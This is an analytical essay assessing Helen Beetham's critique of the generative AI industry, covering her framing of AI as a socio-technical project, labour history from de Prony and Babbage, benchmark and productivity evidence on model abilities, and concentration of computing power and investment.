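# Helen Beetham's critique of the AI industry: hype, concentrated power and hidden costs

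## Who is Helen Beetham, and what does she mean by calling AI a project?

Helen Beetham is a British researcher, lecturer and consultant in digital education. Since 2023 she has criticised the generative AI industry in a newsletter, talks and essays. Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other media from patterns learned in large collections of existing work. The best-known examples, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which engineers train to predict text. Beetham approaches these systems through political economy, the study of how ownership, labour and state power shape what a society produces and who benefits. She accuses the industry of hype (claims that go beyond the evidence and attract users, investment or favourable policy), of concentrating power in a few firms, and of leaving other people to bear the costs. These criticisms rest on her view that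 the term "artificial intelligence" names a programme that particular people and companies pursue, rather than a kind of technology like the steam engine.

Beetham began a degree in artificial intelligence and cognitive science at the University of Sussex but did not finish it. She told Carles Vidal, in the interview *AI Can Fail You*, that she studied AI in the 1980s and has worked in education technology since the 1990s. According to the Berliner Gazette, an online magazine that publishes her, she took a leading role in programmes at Jisc, the UK body for digital services in education, from 2004. Universities in Britain and abroad use her Digital Capabilities framework, and she has worked for the EU, UNICEF and UNESCO. She therefore writes as an insider in education technology, having spent two decades helping universities bring computers into classrooms. She is not a machine-learning engineer,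 an economist or a historian. Her interviews with more than 50 academics were about how they teach, and for facts about the AI industry she relies mostly on other people's research and reporting.

She started her newsletter, "imperfect offerings", to write about technology in education, and generative AI took it over. Belshaw, in *Taking seriously the noise and free-floating anxiety*, reproduces a passage in which she hopes that education will answer back, so that she can think about something else. That has not happened yet. The main texts and talks are these:

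- 12 December 2023: the keynote to the winter summit of the Association for Learning Technology (ALT), a date that Lancaster University's *Ethics and AI* confirms. Later that month Beetham answered the audience's questions in a newsletter post, *Whose ethics?*
- 28 March 2024: *how not to talk about ai in education*, an article for a London School of Economics (LSE) blog.
- June 2024: *University learning in an age of 'artificial intelligence'*, the slides of a talk at Oxford.
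- January to July 2025: the *imperfect offerings podcast*, conversations with educators and other critics of AI.
- 2025: *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education*, her fiercest essay.
- Online by April 2026: Vidal's interview, in which she looks back at her early predictions.

### Whose intelligence counts

In the LSE article, Beetham starts from the EU and OECD's shared definition of AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition covers ChatGPT, but also timetabling software, student dashboards and programs that follow hand-written rules. She concludes that AI is better understood as a "socio-technical project" than as a specific technique.

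Beetham's argument that AI is a project depends on her second observation, that the promise has stayed the same while the techniques changed. Since the 1950s, people in the field have picked out certain computer outputs, called them intelligent, and promised to deliver more of them given enough investment. The variety of techniques called AI would not be enough to support her conclusion, because "medicine" also covers techniques that have little in common, and nobody concludes that medicine is merely somebody's plan.

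This leads to her central idea, that every definition of artificial intelligence also defines whose intelligence counts. Her Oxford slides quote Herbert Simon, one of the makers of a theorem-proving program called the Logic Theorist, who proposed in 1956 to start with "some of the most advanced human activities" and work back to the simplest. Beetham quotes the remark without much comment, but Simon was assuming a ranking, with proving theorems at the top and the work of a nurse or a cook somewhere below. Researchers later found that seeing and grasping, which had looked simple, were far harder to program than logic.

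A more recent and more direct example is OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This measure leaves out unpaid and badly paid work. Beetham remarks that "productivity" could often replace "intelligence" in the industry's writing, and the charter's definition is already almost a definition of productivity.

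She therefore prefers to call what generative systems make "synthetic media", a phrase that describes a product without attributing a mind to the system. She sees a chain of people behind a chatbot's answer: the writers of the training text, the data workers who refine the model, the engineers who write its standing instructions, and the user who types the question. In her account, the model reorganises people's textual work and is not an author. The term applies well to chatbots and image generators but less well to software agents, which may produce a booking or a repaired program, and "media" is an odd word for either.

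### From Babbage to Dartmouth

Beetham's account of this history begins with arithmetic. She told the We Are Open podcast that people need the history to see what interests are at work in the project.

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms. A few eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. A second group, the calculators, turned the formulas into columns of simple sums. Then several dozen "computers", most of whom knew only how to add and subtract, did the sums. De Prony said that he had resolved to manufacture logarithms as one manufactures pins. (The passage in Carrigan (2015), in *Charles Babbage's precursor to Mechanical Turk*, gives the remark to Charles Babbage, who in fact quoted it from de Prony.)

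Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, drew a general rule from cases like this. Adam Smith had attributed the gains from dividing labour to practice, time saved between tasks and the invention of machines. Babbage added that it saves on wages, because an employer can buy, for each step, "precisely that quantity of skill and knowledge which is required for it". He applied this to mental work as well as manual. The Babbage principle is to split a job into steps so that each can go to the cheapest worker or machine able to do it.

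Suppose, with invented figures, that a report takes eight hours, two of which need a specialist paid £40 an hour. The other six are searching, summarising and formatting, which someone paid £12 an hour can do. Giving the specialist the whole job costs a firm £320, while splitting it costs £80 plus £72, or £152. Nobody works any faster, so the £168 saving comes entirely from not paying the specialist's rate for work that doesn't need a specialist. If software does those six hours of work for £10, and someone paid £12 an hour spends an hour and a half correcting its output, the total falls to £108.

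Harry Braverman, an American metalworker turned writer, put this arithmetic at the centre of *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). In his reading, the principle concerns the price of labour more than its efficiency, because an employer pays less for a skill by dividing it among several workers than by hiring one person who has all of it. Employers therefore have a reason to break up skilled jobs even when this doesn't improve the quality of the work, and knowledge of the whole process gradually passes from workers to management. In the example, the person on £12 an hour never sees the specialist's part and so never learns it.

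Beetham applies almost the same argument to generative AI. She writes that the point of automating mental work is to "turn expensive, specialist expertise into data work", meaning the labelling, ranking and correcting that make a model usable. Some of this work goes to a smaller number of experts, who work harder, and the rest goes to casual workers.

The inference could fail for two reasons. First, customers may order more reports. In the example, each report takes a quarter of the specialist hours it took before, so specialists lose work unless customers order four times as many. Sometimes they do, and we can't tell in advance from Babbage's principle whether they will. Second, Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher in online learning, objects that data work is more like construction than service because it produces something that lasts. A set of labelled examples can serve every later user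 of the model, while a pin-maker has to return to work each day. Beetham's answer, in effect, is that the volume of data work keeps growing and now draws in programmers, doctors and lawyers. That may well be true, but growth in the total doesn't show that the same work has to be done repeatedly. To answer Downes she would need figures for human work per task completed, and she does not give any.

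The soundest part of Beetham's history is about labour. Simon Schaffer, a historian of science whom the AA School quotes on Babbage, observed that making machines look intelligent required making the labour force around them "invisible". That observation could support Beetham's whole treatment of chatbots. But Babbage's machine did less than a line from Babbage to ChatGPT suggests. Only an unfinished prototype existed in his lifetime, as Whitson points out in *The Difference Engine*. Dividing the labour had made calculation cheaper long before any engine could, and people went on doing the sums. By the twentieth century many of them were women, and "computer" remained a job title into the 1950s.

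Beetham also draws on Meredith Whittaker, who argued in the magazine *Logic* that planters had developed these methods of control earlier, to manage enslaved people. Plantation records do resemble factory discipline, but the resemblance doesn't show that one came from the other. The influences Babbage himself documented were de Prony's tables and the pin factory.

Beetham next turns to intelligence testing. Once psychologists had turned mental ability into a single number, officials could rank people by it, and eugenicists used such rankings to defend segregation and forced sterilisation. Beetham sees the same assumption in talk about AI. Her slides quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that by 2045 humanity will have multiplied its intelligence a billion-fold, which makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity. Her criticism is fair, but she overstates it when she writes that the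 idea of a single measurable capacity has been discredited for decades. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists still use a general factor to summarise the pattern. The discredited claim is that the number ranks races or measures a person's worth.

The last step is the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The mathematician John McCarthy had introduced the name "artificial intelligence" the year before, in a funding proposal for the workshop. (The LSE article mistakenly places AI's origins at Stanford; the keynote has Dartmouth.) Beetham describes the new name as a rebranding of "automata studies" at the start of the automation boom. McCarthy did want a new name, but partly for academic reasons, to distinguish his subject from automata theory and from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.

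*An introduction to the history of AI* counts Dartmouth among the field's "origin myths" and argues for several genealogies rather than one. That supports Beetham's suspicion of the official story, but it also weakens her own account, which traces a single line of descent. Some of the people in this history wanted cheaper clerical work, while others wanted to know how minds work, which is presumably what drew students to a degree in cognitive science at Sussex.

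### Relational ethics

If AI is a project that rearranges people's work, a list of product defects is the wrong basis for judging its ethics. Most guidance for users is such a list, with advice to watch for bias, check facts and protect data. In the ALT keynote, Beetham proposed a "relational" approach, which means asking how a technology changes relations between people. For example, if a tutor replaces their own comments on essays with generated ones, someone following the usual checklist would ask whether the comments are accurate. Beetham would also ask how the relation between tutor and student has changed, who now does the tutor's former work, and on what terms.

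Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, reaches a similar view from cognitive science. Guest defines AI as a relationship between technology and humans in which an artefact appears to perform human cognitive labour. An alarm clock has this relationship to the knocker-upper, who was paid to wake people for work. The definition depends on whose labour the device seems to take over, and hardly at all on how the device works.

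Downes disputed this too, arguing in response to the 2025 essay that hyper-capitalism could be hostile to human values while AI itself was neutral, with no necessary connection between the two. He is right about techniques, and Beetham half concedes it. She criticises AI "at least in its current" form, and has proposed small models that use open data and belong to the public or to a community, a proposal Carrigan (2025) reposted in *An agenda for repurposing AI in higher education*. They disagree partly because Downes uses "AI" to mean the methods, while Beetham uses it to mean the programme. But if "AI" means what a handful of companies are doing for profit, then "AI serves those companies" is close to true by definition, and the interesting question becomes whether anyone could use the same methods differently.

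The keynote's other main argument is called "Schroedinger's ethics", after the physicist's imaginary cat, which is shut in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is alive. Universities tell students and staff to use AI responsibly. That requires knowing what text went into the model, who refined it and on what terms, and what happens to anything typed into it. The companies keep much of this secret, so users lack the information they need to follow the instruction. In her follow-up post, Beetham concluded that individuals cannot act ethically without an infrastructure that supports informed choices, and that institutions are responsible for building one. She wanted universities to develop shared, open models together, or at least to bargain with the big suppliers as a group, and she wanted students to have room to refuse.

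People can responsibly use many things they cannot inspect, such as medicines, because regulators and pharmacists inspect them. This supports Beetham's conclusion about institutions, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that users can do nothing. She herself advises users to prefer a closed or enterprise version when they upload text, since the supplier may otherwise reuse it. Anyone with access to such a version can make that responsible choice without inspecting the system.

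She also relied on the EU's AI Act but got part of it wrong, writing that it treats all AI systems in education as high risk and that the main responsibility lies with universities as providers. The final Act of 2024 classes particular uses as high risk, such as deciding admissions, assessing students and monitoring exams. It places the heaviest duties on whoever develops a system or puts it on the market. A university that buys a licence is normally a "deployer", with lighter duties. These errors do little harm to her argument, because the firm that can inspect the system is also the one legally required to document how it works.

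### How hype, power and costs connect

In the 2025 essay, these pieces form a loop. Investors have put more into generative AI than its current earnings can repay. They can recover the money only if workplaces and universities rebuild their routines around it, and hype leads them to do so before the evidence is in. Beetham writes that the investors are "relying on the rest of us to make that market for them". Customers who have rebuilt their routines find it expensive to leave, which gives the suppliers power over price, terms and disclosure. That power lets the suppliers take text without payment and hide data work. The hidden labour makes the product look cleverer and cheaper than it is, which feeds the hype.

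The links in Beetham's argument are not equally strong. Energy use and data workers' pay can be measured whether or not the systems work, so that part of her case could hold even if the rest failed. The link between hype and power is more awkward. If the systems do much of what their makers promise, customers may have good reason to adopt them, and the charge of hype weakens. But the Babbage argument then gets stronger, because a more capable machine can take over more of the specialist's eight hours. Beetham makes both cases in one essay, calling generative AI "crap" and warning that if the project succeeds it will push the value of expertise to the floor. The two claims are compatible as alternatives, in which either the money is wasted or the experts lose out, but they can't both be forecasts of what will happen. Which outcome deserves more worry depends on what the systems can do.

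## Are the industry's claims about AI's abilities inflated?

Beetham's view of what AI can do hardened between 2024 and 2025, while the systems were improving. In the LSE article, she wrote that no AI has a general problem-solving ability that transfers easily between fields. She added that language models refer only to "the world of digital content" and would reorganise it without producing new knowledge or reasoning. In the 2025 essay, she argues that generative AI "doesn't tell the truth", that its reasoning is a plausible show, and that larger models bring diminishing returns. She treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as impossible in principle and too expensive in practice. In *After Expertise*, she adds an economist's estimate that productivity gains will be tiny. She gives sources for most of these claims, but they often support less than she concludes from them.

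### Factual errors

Beetham's main evidence on whether AI models are truthful comes from AAAI (2025), a report by the main scientific society for AI research. It states that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly answered fewer than half the questions on SimpleQA, a factual test. The report wrongly credits the test to Google, but OpenAI made it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how. OpenAI hired people to write 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, such as which American TV station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. The writers tried every question on four OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong.

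That is a sensible way to build a hard exam, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misleads its users. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 42.7% right and 48.1% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 28.9% right, but it declined 35% of the questions, and declining to answer is not a false statement. Beetham also writes that things are "even worse" with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On this test, o1-preview, a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o, which is not one and got 60.8% wrong. Her claim has some support elsewhere, because OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its newer reasoning model o3 invented more facts about public figures than o1 had.

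Scores have risen a good deal since. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed wrong answers and near-duplicates from the test, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and kept 1,000 hard questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of them correctly, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 72.1%, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that December. Models do better still when they can look things up. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a wider set of tests, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on a different set for which it could search the web. Some scores from memory are low because models decline to answer when unsure. In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model in the same family, declined 82% of the questions when testers asked them plainly.

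The most recent figures are in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of recall in fields such as law, health and software. In October 2026 the testers removed the questions that had become easy for models. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the remaining questions, at 68%. Accuracy matters less here than the hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's failures in which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 54. These figures imply that out of 100 questions, it gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, and gives a partial answer or none on the other 36.

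Beetham told Vidal that the errors are "not going to go away", and so far they haven't. Even a 5% error rate is high if nobody can tell which answers are wrong. But her statement that AI outputs are wrong at least half the time was doubtful in 2025 and is false of the best models now.

Her explanation of the errors gets Bayesian and frequentist probability backwards. She writes that the Bayesian probability behind machine learning, unlike the frequentist kind taught in schools, does not express the probability of something being true. But a Bayesian probability is a degree of belief that a statement is true, while a frequentist one is the rate at which an event happens over many trials. Part of her point holds without this distinction, because language models learn to predict text, and a false sentence can be very likely text.

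### Apple's puzzles

To support her claim about reasoning, Beetham cites Apple, attributing to it the words "models are not reasoning". Those words do not appear in the main text of Apple's 2025 paper, and its findings are narrower. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles, making each one progressively harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version almost every time but began to fail at about eight disks, and its accuracy fell to zero with more. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the correct procedure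 in the prompt did not help.

In one of the four puzzles, pairs of travellers cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with three seats and more than five pairs, but Apple tested such cases and counted them as failures. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it solved one with 100 pairs. The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Even when the researchers asked for a few moves at a time, the model faltered at around eight disks. However, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports very high accuracy on 15 disks, or 32,767 moves, when models could write a short program to print the moves.

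Newer models collapsed as well. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and success often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain difficulty. They take a sudden drop as a sign of pattern-matching, since real reasoning should get worse gradually. But by their own formula, a small, constant error rate also produces a steep drop. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, it completes a solution of *L* moves with probability *p* to the power *L*. At *p* = 0.999, the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi is 78% with eight disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. A person who understood the method perfectly but slipped once in a thousand moves would "collapse" too. A constant error rate can't explain everything, because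 Claude 3.7 sometimes went wrong earlier with twelve disks than with ten. Still, the experiments mostly test long, exact execution, and Shojaee and colleagues call their own puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

Beetham makes a better argument on the same page of her essay. The reasoning a model displays may not be how it reached its answer, so a reader can't treat it as an account of the method. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier work that found mismatches between displayed reasoning and final answers. Better answers don't remove this problem, which matters most to people who can't judge an answer for themselves.

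### What models did in 2026

François Chollet, a French software engineer, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure reasoning that a model cannot have memorised. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Weaker models remain on sale, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, listed a month earlier, scored 1.9%. A claim about what AI can do may therefore hold for the best model but not for the one that a university or hospital has bought.

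In the encyclopaedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender, a linguist who shares much of Beetham's outlook, objects to arguments from tests of this kind. She argues that without a theory of how a system produces its answers, a score on a finite set of questions does not establish a capability such as reasoning. This is a fair warning about benchmarks, but it has much less force against a proof of an open theorem, for which no answer existed to be memorised. OpenAI announced two new results on the gaps between prime numbers when it launched GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026 it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. A proof-checking program can verify one version of the proof. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who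 had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

These results overturn several of Beetham's claims. Language models have now produced new knowledge and new reasoning, at least in mathematics. The 2025 essay's statement that they offer "only past representations, rehashed" is also wrong, unless "rehashed" describes any proof that builds on earlier mathematics, which would include all human proofs. She claims that today's benchmarks all measure how many people a system can fool, but some use proof checkers, which a system can't fool by sounding convincing.

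Her claim about scale was half right. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a model's error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used in training) raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, cutting the error by a tenth takes about eight times the compute, and halving it takes about a million times. Returns fall steeply, and Beetham was right that the industry had known this since 2020. But it doesn't follow that the models would stop getting more useful. Developers also turned to other methods, such as rewarding models for answers that a program can check and letting them work for longer on each question. In the interview with Vidal, she counted among her successful predictions that generative AI "hasn't kept improving with scale". She has a case if she meant size alone, but the claim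 is badly wrong as a description of what happened to the systems.

### Is general AI impossible?

Beetham lists six thinkers who she says believe AGI is impossible in principle. She misnames two of them, writing "Herbert Dreyfus" for the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and "John Lanier" for the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. More seriously, most of the six don't hold that view.

Chollet doubted that larger language models would be enough for general intelligence, which is partly why he built his tests, but in 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, that aims to build it. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, wrote in 2016 that true AI was "not logically impossible" but "utterly implausible". Lanier objects mainly to the name "artificial intelligence", and would rather we saw these systems as a form of collaboration between the people whose work went into them. Dreyfus argued from the 1960s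 that experts rely on bodily skill and a feel for the situation, which programmers couldn't write down as rules. This was a strong objection to the rule-based AI of the time, but it applies less clearly to systems that learn from examples.

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland does fit the description, arguing in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020) that computers cannot have human-like understanding because they do not live in the world as we do. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij comes close. Bender summarises van Rooij and colleagues (2024) as rejecting "makeism", the belief that researchers can remake human cognition in a computer and so explain it. Van Rooij and colleagues still defend computer models as tools for theory. They also offer a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows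 beyond any practical limit. However, such proofs concern the hardest cases of a problem, and showing that human behaviour is one of them takes a further argument. Even if van Rooij and colleagues are right about remaking a human mind, a machine could do most of a person's job without having one.

A survey supports Beetham's claim that AGI is out of reach of current techniques "according to most AI researchers". The AAAI panel drew on answers from 475 researchers, according to AIhub, and 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* spread the result widely. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, so the answers predate nearly all of the results above.

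Beetham also writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted human-surpassing AI "within a year" in 2024 and by 2025 had put it off until 2029. The first date seems to come from an interview in November 2024, when Altman, asked what he was excited about for 2025, answered AGI and then the birth of his child. Two months earlier he had written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which points to the early 2030s. In January 2025 he said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. So 2029 was an outer limit, and it was earlier than the date he had implied the previous September. Altman is vague, which is useful when raising money, but these statements don't show him pushing back a deadline each year.

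Older forecasts support her case better. The LSE article quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky promising in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence would arrive in "three to eight years", though he later said the magazine that printed the quote had misquoted him. *After Expertise* cites a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern machine learning, that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Hinton overestimated how much of a radiologist's job is reading scans. Deloitte notes that AI has become very good at reading them, but radiologists remain, partly because they also explain results to patients and plan their care.

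### Programmers and productivity

Beetham cites evidence, which she calls astonishing, that AI can slow down even professional programmers. She is almost certainly referring to a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well, and it randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without. This supports what Beetham told Vidal, that experts are less productive with AI than they think. The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and developers who already knew their code very well.

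METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, when they might have to work without AI. The first trial can therefore no longer support a general claim that AI slows experts down, but the new results are too unreliable to show how much AI speeds them up.

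*After Expertise* cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 0.55% over ten years. Acemoglu started with the tasks that AI could affect, about 20% of the economy, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. An average cost saving of about 15% on those tasks would raise productivity by about 0.7%. He then lowered the figure because some of the tasks would be harder to automate. The 2025 essay lists him among people who think AGI is economically unrealisable, but his estimate doesn't address that question.

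Acemoglu's estimate relies on savings measured in experiments with the models of 2022 and 2023, and AI's abilities have changed a great deal since then. If both the share of tasks and the saving doubled, the gain would quadruple to about 2.8%, still far below what the industry promises. National statistics can't yet show whether the estimate is right, because a gain of 0.55% over a decade is about 0.05 percentage points a year, while productivity growth often moves by a whole point from one year to the next. The estimate is still a useful check on the hype because it shows how much of the economy AI would have to reach before a large boom became plausible.

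### Feeble and threatening

Beetham has to explain how a system she calls "crap" can threaten the work of skilled people. She gives one short answer in a post that Belshaw reproduces in *AI and bullshit jobs*: "If AI can 'do' your job, you deserve a better job." On this view, some office work was so empty that even a poor machine could do it. That may be true of some jobs, but it doesn't explain the threat to doctors and lawyers.

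Beetham argues that employers reorganise work around the system, and people then make up for its faults. In *After Expertise*, she describes firms turning their in-house knowledge into data for the model, while professionals write long prompts and check the output. She quotes a study, *Ironies of Generative AI*, which found that users shift "from production to evaluation" and that automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Even a mediocre system can therefore change who does what, and at what wage. Customers can also end up correcting some of the errors. Crooked Timber's *AI and the reshuffling of labor* (2026) describes a couple amused by the mistakes in an AI translation, which had turned a "lookout point" on a plan into a "point of view". The husband then remarked that they were probably robbing a local translator of a job.

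This answer removes the contradiction for the models of 2023 to 2025. For models that need less correction, whether it does so depends on how much work checking takes. As an invented example, suppose someone checks 100 AI-written documents, taking two minutes to read each and ten to fix each faulty one. The job takes 700 minutes if 50 documents are faulty and 250 if five are. The errors have fallen by 90% but the human work by only 64%, because the checker still has to read everything to find the five. The checker also has to know enough to recognise them. This is Beetham's "expertise paradox", that using AI safely takes the skill it is supposed to replace.

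Where a program can do the checking, as with a formal proof or well-tested software, most of that human work disappears and her explanation no longer applies. The Babbage argument still applies, because it doesn't depend on the machine being weak. Her worry about junior staff applies in either case. If AI takes the routine work that beginners used to learn from, employers save money now but may later find that nobody has the experience to check the rest.

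## Who gains power from AI, and is its spread inevitable?

In *AI and the privatisation of everything*, a post from November 2023, Beetham attributes a few companies' growing control of AI to "deliberate business strategies and buy-outs" rather than to anything in the technology. The economist Kasy takes nearly the opposite view, that market power is an intrinsic feature of AI. Training a model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. Suppose that training costs £1 billion. A firm with 100 million customers can recover the money by charging each of them £10, but a firm with one million customers has to charge £1,000, so the bigger firm wins without having to buy its rivals.

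The right remedy depends on why the market concentrates. If Beetham is right, competition authorities could keep it open by blocking takeovers. If Kasy is right, a market they broke up would tend to concentrate again, and the public would need a direct say over what AI systems are for, as Kasy proposes. But Beetham's own remedies rely on public ownership and fit Kasy's explanation better than hers.

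### Chips, researchers and rules

Anyone who trains a large model needs computing power. In her 2025 post *Marking the Government's homework on public sector AI*, Beetham cites estimates that Nvidia has 98% of the world market in graphics processors for AI. That figure excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and Google trains Gemini on its own chips. Even so, buyers of Nvidia's chips have to wait for them. Beetham noticed that Nscale, which is planning a data centre in Essex, had announced room for 45,000 Nvidia chips when Nvidia had allocated it 10,000. Most firms rent computing power instead, and in mid-2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60% of that market, according to the analysts Synergy Research Group.

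AI researchers tend to go where the computing power is. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, says in Times Higher Education's *Academic minds 'vital' as fears grow over 'out of control' AI* that a single training run can cost several million dollars, and that his friends at Google's DeepMind have in practice "an infinite research budget". In 2011, new AI PhD graduates in North America split about evenly between industry and universities. By 2022, Stanford University's AI Index found, about 71% went to industry and 20% to universities. The move to industry doesn't only help established companies, though, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

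In *How the right to education is undermined by AI*, Beetham also accuses the industry of having "attacked its own ethicists" and "bribed or bullied governments" into weakening their rules. Some well-known cases fit the first charge. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, though Google maintains that she resigned. Google fired the other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in 2023 but kept a separate office for responsible AI.

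Beetham offers evidence of influence for the second charge, but none of bribery. Her best British example is the Competition and Markets Authority. Ministers forced out its chair in January 2025 and replaced him with a former head of Amazon UK, while the authority was investigating Amazon's cloud business. (A few lines later she mistakenly calls him a former head of Google.) Lobbyists don't always win. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a safety bill that several AI companies opposed, but he signed a narrower one a year later.

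Beetham sometimes exaggerates the scale of the AI industry. She writes that OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft are each worth as much as the GDP of Africa. In spring 2025 this was about right for Nvidia and Microsoft, but investors valued OpenAI at some $300 billion, roughly a tenth of Africa's GDP.

### More money, not less

In 2023 Beetham remarked that the big companies were already investing less in AI systems. Amazon and Meta did cut their total capital spending that year, though Amazon did so mainly because it was building fewer warehouses. But the remark was badly wrong about where the industry was going. Morales (2026) reported in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* that the total had passed $1 trillion by July 2026, with another $745 billion expected in 2026 alone.

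Future commitments are larger still. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count cited in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of the same count, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, almost half of it for leases that have not yet started, some lasting 30 years. The total includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Meta's consumer gadgets and Alphabet's content licences, and leaves out existing leases and debts.

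These figures refute Beetham's forecast but support her argument. Very few companies can sign a 30-year lease on a data centre. Alphabet and Meta, among the most profitable companies in the world, now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in, so they need paying customers more urgently than in 2023. Beetham made a better prediction in a passage that Belshaw reproduces, writing that when returns faltered, the industry would find another story to "keep driving capital towards the biggest platforms".

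### Rival laboratories and cheaper models

A market can be expensive to enter and still be competitive. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep overtaking one another. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek shook stock markets with a strong chatbot that, according to the start-up magazine Sifted, it had apparently built at a fraction of the Western price. OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens (short pieces of text) in March 2023, and $2.50 for the stronger GPT-4o in August 2024. Prices for a given quality have kept falling since.

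Beetham warned in 2025 that "this is the cheapest AI you will ever use", meaning that suppliers were selling at a loss and would raise prices once workplaces depended on them. They may still try, but customers who can switch to an almost equally good model have some protection.

But the rivals are less independent than they look. OpenAI's agreements to buy computing could cost it over $1 trillion, and The National (2025) reports that other big technology groups are providing most of the finance. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and rent it computers. Beetham pointed out a similar dependence in 2023, when she wrote that small specialist models for teachers were still built on the big firms' models and that those firms could later take them over. Open weights reduce that dependence, because the maker can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, but whoever runs it still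 needs chips. Her case about concentration is therefore much stronger for computing power than for models.

### Governments and armies

In an abstract for a 2025 keynote, published in ALT's *When speaking truth is not enough*, Beetham calls AI a "state-corporate enterprise". She cites military research funding as part of her evidence. From the 1960s, the US Defense Department's research agency paid for much of the work at the leading American AI laboratories. But the same agency also funded the beginnings of the internet, on which the open education movement that Beetham admires depends, so military funding shows who wanted a technology more clearly than who will end up using it.

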